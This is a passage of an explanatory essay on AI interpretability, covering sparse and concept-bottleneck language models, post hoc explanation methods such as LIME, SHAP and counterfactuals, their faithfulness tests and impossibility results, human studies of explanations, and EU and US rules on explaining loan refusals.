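Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in this detail. They chose circuits that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, single components still served several functions. The researchers also acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness than freezing components at their averages. OpenAI acknowledged that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

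A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, calculations in blocks run about 16 times faster than other calculations. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to become as efficient as ordinary ones.

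Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the whole network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many. They concluded that training a readable frontier model this way is not feasible.

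### Attempts since then

OpenAI's circuits explain selected tasks, which leaves open how much of the rest of the model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this one weight at a time. They set a nonzero weight to zero, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter.

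About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable short description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helped, but the other 85% still had no such description. Even a reliable description shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the activations instead of the weights. Their five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. They had a language model describe a neuron from examples and then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing.

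When the prompt was about a hungry boy "looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's confidence in "eat". On 14 of 15 further prompts, reaching 95% took at most 50 neurons. The increase in model size also looked modest. The researchers estimate that a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to predict equally well. Nobody knows whether these results hold for models that do more than write children's stories.

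### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a model turn its input into recognisable concepts and base its prediction only on those. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* points out that this often reduces accuracy, because the list of concepts may leave out something the task requires.

The company Guide Labs has used a looser version in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra layer just before the output that rewrites the network's activations as a sum of three parts: about 33,000 labelled concepts, three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learns itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum of contributions, much like our applicant's score in the EBM. At most 160 concepts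 contribute to any one prediction.

The concepts account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions, but that figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the labelled ones account for a smaller share. The labels may also be incomplete. For instance, a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. The layers that determine which concepts are active are still an ordinary, opaque network. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

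Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8% and the best of them reached 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from making the model readable. In smaller experiments with and without the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with model size. When they also removed the unexplained remainder, the model lost so much ability that they put it back.

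None of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic has announced a flagship language model that works in either of these ways. The cost of computing is enough to explain this for weight-sparse models. The concept layer costs much less, since it makes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, but nobody has shown that it works in a frontier model, and it would leave most of the network unexplained.

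OpenAI's researchers see more promise in using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to carry the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark.

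## How far can a single decision be explained after the fact?

Post hoc methods can give good answers to narrow questions about a bank's neural network, such as how a loan applicant's predicted risk would change if her debts fell slightly. Those answers are much less reliable as general accounts of how the model treats debt. Barez and colleagues point out that even a good attribution identifies only which inputs matter, not the computation that connects them to the output.

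### LIME: a simple formula around one case

LIME, a method from 2016, describes a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to hold near one case. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant, with somewhat higher or lower income and debts, and runs each copy through the bank's network. It then looks for the formula that best reproduces the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that resemble her most. With two input variables, it chooses the numbers a, b and c that minimise the sum, over all copies, of

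closeness × (network's output − (a + b × income + c × debts))²

The formula is 0.51 − 1.03 × income + 1.59 × debts when it is fitted to the network's total before conversion into a probability, using copies very close to the applicant. Every extra 1,000 euros of debt adds about 0.16 to her total, and every extra 1,000 euros of income subtracts about 0.10. The formula resembles the bank's scorecard but holds only for people like her. For the second applicant, who earns 60,000 euros and owes 10,000, the multiplier for debts is −0.21 instead of 1.59.

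If the copies range widely enough to cover both applicants, LIME blends two different patterns and may describe neither. The user has to choose how widely the copies range, and no single range is correct in general.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, published in 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are the input variables, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

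Suppose another lender's model puts a borrower's risk of default at 0.30 when it knows nothing about her, 0.20 when it knows only her income, 0.50 when it knows only her debts, and 0.60 when it knows both. The credit for each variable depends on which one the model learns first, so Shapley's rule averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debts |
|---|---|---|
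| Income first | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 |
| Debts first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 |
| Average | 0 | +0.30 |

The two scores add up to 0.30, the gap between 0.60 and 0.30. But income receives a score of zero even though it changed the estimate in both orders. Her income makes her look less risky when considered alone, but riskier once her debts are included. A variable that the model didn't use would also receive zero, so the borrower can't tell from the score whether her income was unused or had opposite effects in the two orders.

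The Shapley values don't show the effect of combining income and debts. Income alone contributes −0.10, debts alone contribute +0.20, and the two together add another +0.20. Shapley's rule splits that last amount equally between them, which happens to cancel income's own effect and make its Shapley value zero. An additive model with a separate table for the pair would show all three numbers.

For any number of variables n, the score of variable i is

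φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of variables that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's estimate given only the variables in S. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. With two variables, each order has a weight of one half.

A trained network can't run with an input missing, so the program has to fill in a value. The usual version of SHAP keeps the borrower's debts, replaces the borrower's income with the incomes of randomly chosen people, and averages the predictions. Another version uses only the incomes of people with similar debts. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions generally give different Shapley values unless the variables are independent, and income and debts rarely are.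 The usual version also tests the model on unlikely combinations, such as a very low income with enormous debts. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not the artificial ones.

Thirty input variables have more than a billion subsets, so in practice programs estimate the scores from a sample. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, fits a weighted formula to the sampled subsets, much as LIME fits one to altered copies of the input.

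In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) object to more than the sampling. One of their examples is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, SHAP gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25, even though the first alone guarantees the output.

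SHAP scores measure something few people would ask about, which is a fairer criticism than calling them misleading, as some researchers do. Learning that the second input is 1 does raise the expected output, from 0.75 to 1.25, as long as the first is unknown. But someone who wants to know what could have changed this particular result will draw the wrong conclusion from the scores.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP's rankings with those of their own alternative, using a score that equals 1 when the top of both lists matches perfectly. The average score was 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers, but close to 0 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong a claim for the flower dataset.

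### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, also from 2017, needs a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have a slope almost everywhere, as a neural network's does. The user picks a baseline, which is a reference case such as a black image or an average borrower. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real case and records how steeply the output responds to each variable along the way. The score is the average slope multiplied by the distance travelled:

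IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. For the bank's network, the calculation can be done by hand. Our applicant's total is 0.60, and the scores depend heavily on whom we compare her with:

| Baseline | Total at baseline | Score for income | Score for debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no debts | −0.05 | −2.72 | +3.37 |
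| Income 40,000 euros, debts 10,000 euros | −0.97 | +0.72 | +0.85 |

In both rows the scores add up to the difference between her total and the baseline's, but income counts in her favour in the first row and against her in the second. Both results are correct, because earning 30,000 euros is better than earning nothing and worse than earning 40,000. A letter that named income as a reason for refusal without mentioning the comparison would omit what makes the statement true or false.

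### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define the ideal version as the smallest change v for which the decision on x + v differs from the decision on the original input x.

Our applicant would have got the loan if she had owed 3,800 euros less, earned 5,900 more, or owed 2,700 less and earned 1,700 more. Which change is smallest depends on how we measure it. The combined change is smallest in straight-line distance, but it adds up to 4,400 euros, so paying off 3,800 is smaller by total amount. Neither measure takes into account how hard it is for her to get a raise.

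A counterfactual's great advantage is that anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the new figures. If the program that found it solved the optimisation problem exactly, no smaller change would have worked. But Günther and colleagues explain that practical programs usually just search nearby cases until they find one with a different outcome. The counterfactual is still true of that case, but a smaller change might also have worked.

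### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Researchers test an explanation of a large network's decision by changing the model or the input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare it with.

An early test of this kind concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change drastically. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Maps based on plain gradients passed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when the later layers were randomized. These maps mostly traced the edges in the picture,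 which is why they had looked convincing.

Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. Checking whether several methods agree on the same case is a stricter test. In Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed reported running into conflicting explanations in their everyday work. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German credit records. The methods showed similar patterns for loan size and duration, but they did not always agree on the direction or strength of a variable's effect.

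Some disagreement between explanations is noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain its predictions for the same 120 people repeatedly. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. Patel then kept the same model but rounded people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands, in two different ways, before passing them to it. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its usual noise under all six schemes, while LIME's did so under only two. Depending on the scheme, 45% to 94% of people got a substantially different KernelSHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

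The change in scores is less alarming than it sounds. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, rounding the ages is equivalent to explaining a slightly different person against a slightly different background population, so the scores should change somewhat. The ranking of the variables hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A lender that publishes exact scores would notice the difference, but one that reports only the top few reasons might not.

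Researchers have also tried to measure faithfulness directly. For a model that reads text, two common measures are

sufficiency = score for the whole text − score for the selected words alone

comprehensiveness = score for the whole text − score for the text without the selected words

If an explanation selects the right words, sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high. But suppose a loan file contains both "bankrupt" and "in arrears", and either term is enough for the model to refuse the loan. An explanation that selects only "bankrupt" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because that word alone produces the refusal, but zero on comprehensiveness, because the model still refuses without it. A third measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how the output will respond to many small changes in the input.

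*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. It argues that all three are legitimate ways to make a vague requirement specific, and that the choice has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. This seems right, and it means that a company that calls its explanations faithful has to state which test they passed and why that test suits the people who will rely on them.

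The standard methods at least beat chance on such tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested them on a small language model using 100 texts. LIME and KernelSHAP found influential words better than either random selection or deleting one word at a time. On one task, LIME scored 4.8 for comprehensiveness and KernelSHAP 4.7, measured in log-odds, compared with 4.1 for single deletions.

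The results are weaker for features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gave SHAP scores to 116 features and then changed each feature to measure its effect. In one of the two set-ups, the size of the score correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26. The sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect (correlation −0.05).

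### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Poor test results might only mean that someone needs to invent a better method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that for a large family of methods the problem is more basic. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline.
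- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each variable gets the score it would get if its curve were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters have often presented this as a reason to trust them.

Suppose a developer sees the score for debts and wants to infer whether a bit more debt would raise or lower this applicant's risk. Call the worst-case chance of recognising a model in which it raises the risk the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of recognising one in which it lowers the risk the specificity. The theorem states that

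sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the developer has no guarantee of doing better. The proof leaves the model unchanged for everyone similar to the applicant and alters it for people very different from the applicant. Because the scores depend on the baseline, these changes can push the score for debts to any value without changing the effect of debts on the applicant.

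The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value, with part of the baseline population lying outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and differently elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem doesn't imply that every SHAP score is wrong, because real training might never produce the awkward models in the proof.

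Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. In one task, they raised and lowered one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted which direction increased the output. In a second, they checked whether attributions identified the inputs to which the model was most sensitive. Across both tasks, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

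Later work has mostly found further limits. Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation reveals about the rest of the model. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general. Both become informative if the developer also guarantees that the model is suitably simple, for instance that the trees are shallow or that the output can't change too abruptly. This matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the whole model from a few explanations, but less to our applicant. She can use the information that debts of 16,000 euros would have got her the loan even if it reveals nothing about anyone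 else.

If two variables are closely correlated, equally good models can rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of the variables by importance can then simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every variable in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example, a credit model uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining it on the same data with a different random start could change which of the two appears as the main reason for a refusal.

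The explanation of a decision can vary with the type of model as well as with retraining. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), different types of model can agree on their predictions but receive different SHAP attributions.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between variables that can't be separated. This suits a researcher who wants to know which variables matter in the data, but the average may not explain why a lender refused a particular applicant, because only one of those models made the decision. The lender can explain its current model faithfully and accept that next year's model might produce a different explanation.

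### Which uses survive

Several uses remain valid despite the theorems. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for a purely additive model SHAP gives each variable's contribution minus its average contribution, though both kinds of model can be interpreted without SHAP. The plain gradient is reliable for a very small change to a single input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In one of their examples, which has ten inputs and limits how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms. A computer can do this quickly for a credit model.

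Attributions can also help with debugging if the developer treats them as leads. Suppose the bank's past records include the number of reminder letters each borrower received. Borrowers get these letters only after missing payments, so the variable leaks the answer into the training data and will be useless for new applicants. If SHAP attributes most of a prediction to reminder letters, the developer will probably spot the leak at once, and can confirm it by removing the variable and retraining the model. Following a wrong lead wastes an afternoon, but an applicant who receives the same score in a refusal letter has no way to check it. Lenders are nevertheless interested in using scores this way, and Shanklin and colleagues analyse a US bank's proposal to select the reasons in refusal letters with a variant of Shapley values.

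### What the companies built on these methods

Google Cloud launched AI Explanations on 21 November 2019. The service offered integrated gradients and a sampled version of Shapley values, and Google later moved it to its newer platform, Vertex AI. The company's announcement, *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019), presented it as a way to understand "why the model made the decisions it did". Customers could use the results to improve their models, or share the results with the people who used those models. The announcement included praise from four customers as evidence but no measurements of faithfulness.

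Other companies built on similar methods. IBM released AI Explainability 360 in 2019 as free software, with a range of methods for different audiences. Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify in 2020, which uses a version of KernelSHAP. Microsoft combined attributions and counterfactuals in a dashboard for its Azure machine-learning service.

In Google's announcement, Frey warned that any explanation method has limitations, and that these explanations reflect patterns the model has found without revealing fundamental relationships in the data or the population. But Frey assumed that the scores correctly describe the model, which the later theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau did that work as an intern at Google, with co-authors from the company's research laboratories.

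## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Tests of faithfulness check an explanation against a model and don't involve people. Experiments with people measure whether explanations improve their understanding or decisions. On average, explanations improve decisions very little, and seeing how a model works sometimes makes people worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Seeing inside the model

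*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), from Microsoft Research, reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple formula. Some participants saw its multipliers, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula had two input variables for some participants and eight for others. All the versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

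In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the two-variable formula guessed best. They also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-variable version as a black box. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, even though most people would have made better estimates by copying the model.

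The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

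Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload: people who are concentrating on the multipliers overlook the unusual apartment. The effect of the warning fits this account. But the participants were online workers using one kind of model, and a bank's loan officers might behave differently. The visible formula also helped the researchers, who chose the unusual apartment because they could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. A developer looking for faults can use a formula in this way, but a person with a dozen prices to estimate may not think to do so.

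### How specialists read the charts

Developers misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census records. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Each participant saw either the curves of Microsoft's EBM or SHAP charts for a different model of similar accuracy.

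Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age, although the researchers counted any expression of doubt as noticing it. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect, could not think why, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. They gave about half of them charts with the variable names rearranged, so that the least influential variables appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Everyone had access to a tutorial, yet only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores on a chart of a single decision represented. More than half did not understand them at all.

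Participants read the EBM's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort, which supports the case for models that are interpretable by design. However, Microsoft was again testing its own tool. If specialists misread these charts, a bank should not expect an applicant it has refused to understand the same scores in a letter.

### Deciding with an AI's advice

Companies also offer explanations to the employees who make the final decision. In theory, a loan officer who sees a predicted risk of 65% and the reasons for it would know when to overrule the model, so the officer and the model together would do better than either alone.

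*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from what MIT Sloan counts as 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Where people outperformed the AI to begin with, the combination did better than either alone. Adding explanations made no reliable difference to the combination's performance.

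*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. People helped by an AI with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of this improvement came from the AI's predictions. Adding explanations to the predictions improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with both would outperform a randomly chosen person with only predictions about 52.5% of the time.

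Even that may overstate the benefit, which was estimated at 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with the lowest. The estimates were 0.11 for input attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the data do not show that one type is better than another.

A small average effect on accuracy can hide harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. If an AI is right more often than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, including a bad explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies found gains from explanations only where the AI alone beat both people working alone and people working with the AI. A better test is to measure the effect separately when the AI is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative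 LLM Explanations* (2026) did this for explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not improve average accuracy, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

Explanations do not always lead to over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people more likely to follow good advice or reject bad advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and did not measurably reduce their ability to overrule mistakes. Cau and Spano (2025) found that the effect can depend on the reader. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, explanations of individual decisions reduced over-reliance among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among people who do.

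Feedback may matter more than the explanation's format. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the studies that Vaccaro's team had pooled. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people also learned the right answers, the pair did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. A plausible reason is that people who learn the right answers can work out when to believe the AI.

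But no study in the collection deliberately varied feedback, so the difference might have another cause. Loan officers would in any case struggle to get such feedback, because a default can take years to appear and the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The figure of −0.31 does not show that explanations did harm, because it is measured against the best solo performer, not against the same team without explanations.

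People's own opinions are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants saw charts explaining an AI's decisions, with and without text from a language model. The text raised their sense of understanding by 0.47 standard deviations and their trust by 0.39, but neither measures actual understanding. Microsoft's 2022 standard lets each product team choose how to evaluate understanding, and a team that relied on such a survey could easily conclude that people understood an explanation when it had only reassured them.

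### True reasons that do not help

A faithful explanation can also fail to tell applicants what to do next. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 correctly explained that the assets were over the limit. If the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

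An explanation of a refusal is useful only if it mentions something the person can change in every independent reason for the refusal. Arunkumar tested this on 141,750 explanations by 20 language models, using seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. When several reasons applied, the correctness of the stated reasons predicted whether acting on them would work no better than guessing (a score of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). People would still have been refused after acting on 37% of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full.

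The frontier models did much better than the small ones, and 92% to 99% of their explanations in such cases gave the person a way to succeed. These figures are upper limits, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would work, even if the explanation did not say what to change. The cases were also artificial combinations of facts, so the failure rate among real applicants could be higher or lower.

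Counterfactuals are meant to solve this problem, but they also have limits. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports the objection that they give people a target but not a way to reach it. Their wording can also be hard to understand. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts on European data protection requirements assessed automated explanations of a credit decision. According to one explanation, the result would change if "checking_account" exceeded 0.50, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the developer scaled the data. In the loan-assessment experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactuals tended to lower participants' understanding of the information on the screen.

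*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that people read more into a counterfactual than it states. Suppose a stricter bank used the same network and refused everyone with a risk above 35%. It could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of 12,000 euros. She might reasonably assume that smaller debts would lower her risk further, and pay off everything. The network would then put her risk at 38%, and the bank would refuse her. The paper proposes attaching a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions hold for that model.

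### What the law gives a refused applicant

Of the main European and American rules, European data protection law comes closest to requiring companies to explain the mechanism. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person facing an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Our applicant should learn that the bank used only her income and debts, and roughly how it weighed them. Telling her only "debts" would probably not be enough. The bank could add a counterfactual, but the Court did not require one.

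The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The first, in Article 13, requires the developer to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. In credit scoring the developer owes this duty to the bank, so the applicant gets nothing from it directly. It also doesn't require the developer to reconstruct the computation behind each score.

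Article 86 lets the applicant ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The bank might tell her that its model estimated her risk at 65%, that it refuses everyone above 50%, and that her debts were high for her income. The article can also cover cases where an employee makes the final decision, which makes it useful where the data protection rule on automated decisions does not apply. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

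Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the start date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. A bank could therefore argue that applicants cannot rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

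American law requires lenders to give the main factors behind a refusal and little else. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the reasons must be accurate even when the model is opaque. But a lender could write "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form, without telling the applicant what level would be acceptable. The official commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. This is sensible for keeping readers' attention, and ITI similarly warned in 2020 that people tune out explanations with too much detail. But an applicant with five independent grounds for refusal could fix all four on the list and still be refused.

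None of these laws guarantees the applicant advice that will work.

### What a firm can honestly offer

With a scoring model, a bank can already do better than the legal minimum. It could write to our applicant:

"Our model put your risk of default at 65%, and our limit is 50%. It used only your income and your debts. If your debts had been 16,000 euros and your income the same, your risk would have been 49% and we would have lent you the money. We may change the model before you apply again."

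The bank can check every sentence in the letter by running the model, and it needs no attribution scores to write them. If there were other grounds for refusal, the letter would have to list them all. The bank should not claim that reducing her debts to 16,000 euros would actually make the applicant a safer borrower. But it could promise to honour the figure for six months, which would remove the risk that she pays off 4,000 euros and the bank then assesses her with a new model.

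If an ordinary rule system refused a customer's request and a chatbot only reports the decision, the company can calculate the reasons from the rules and have the chatbot put them into words. Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision procedure in this way. Instructing a chatbot to list every rule that caused the refusal also helped, though less reliably than calculating the reasons would.

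If the chatbot itself decided that a customer does not qualify for a refund, the company has less to offer. It can disclose the policy it gave the chatbot and the documents the chatbot retrieved, rerun the request with one fact changed, and have an employee review the result. It has no general way to confirm that the chatbot's stated reason produced the answer, so it should not present that reason as a record of how the chatbot reached it.

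Supporting evidence is often more useful to a customer than a chatbot's explanation of how it reached its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of an AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may simply prefer evidence. But a customer who receives the exact clause of the refund policy can check whether it covers her case, even if nobody knows how much the clause influenced the chatbot's answer.

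## Can researchers work out what a language model is computing?

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing a refund may have nothing to do with why it refused, so researchers look for the real reason in the model's activations. For some short prompts, they have reconstructed several of the steps between question and answer and checked them by changing the activations. These accounts are partial and take a lot of work to produce. The same tools have also done surprisingly badly at the simpler job of detecting something researchers already knew to look for.

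### More concepts than neurons

Most neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated things, so it is hard to work out what the model is computing by examining one neuron at a time. This approach sometimes works in image classifiers, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and to car wheels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigated a likely cause of the mixed responses. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap. The paper calls this superposition.

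Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to keep track of five topics. It can give each topic its own direction in a plane, with the five directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Poetry | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tax | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Rabbits | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Computer code | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The network checks for a topic by multiplying the two activations by that topic's numbers and adding the results. A text about Texas produces activations of 1.00 and 0.00. Texas scores 1.00, poetry and computer code score 0.31, and tax and rabbits score −0.81. If the network discards scores of 0.31 or lower, only Texas remains. But neuron 1 responds to all five topics, so a researcher who examined only that neuron could not give it a sensible label.

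The scheme fails when topics coincide. A text about taxes in Texas produces activations of 0.19 and 0.59. Texas and tax score 0.19 each and poetry scores 0.62, so the network detects poetry and misses both of the real topics. This matters less when topics are rare. If each topic appears independently in one text out of ten, two or more coincide in about 8% of texts, compared with 0.1% if each appears in one out of a hundred.

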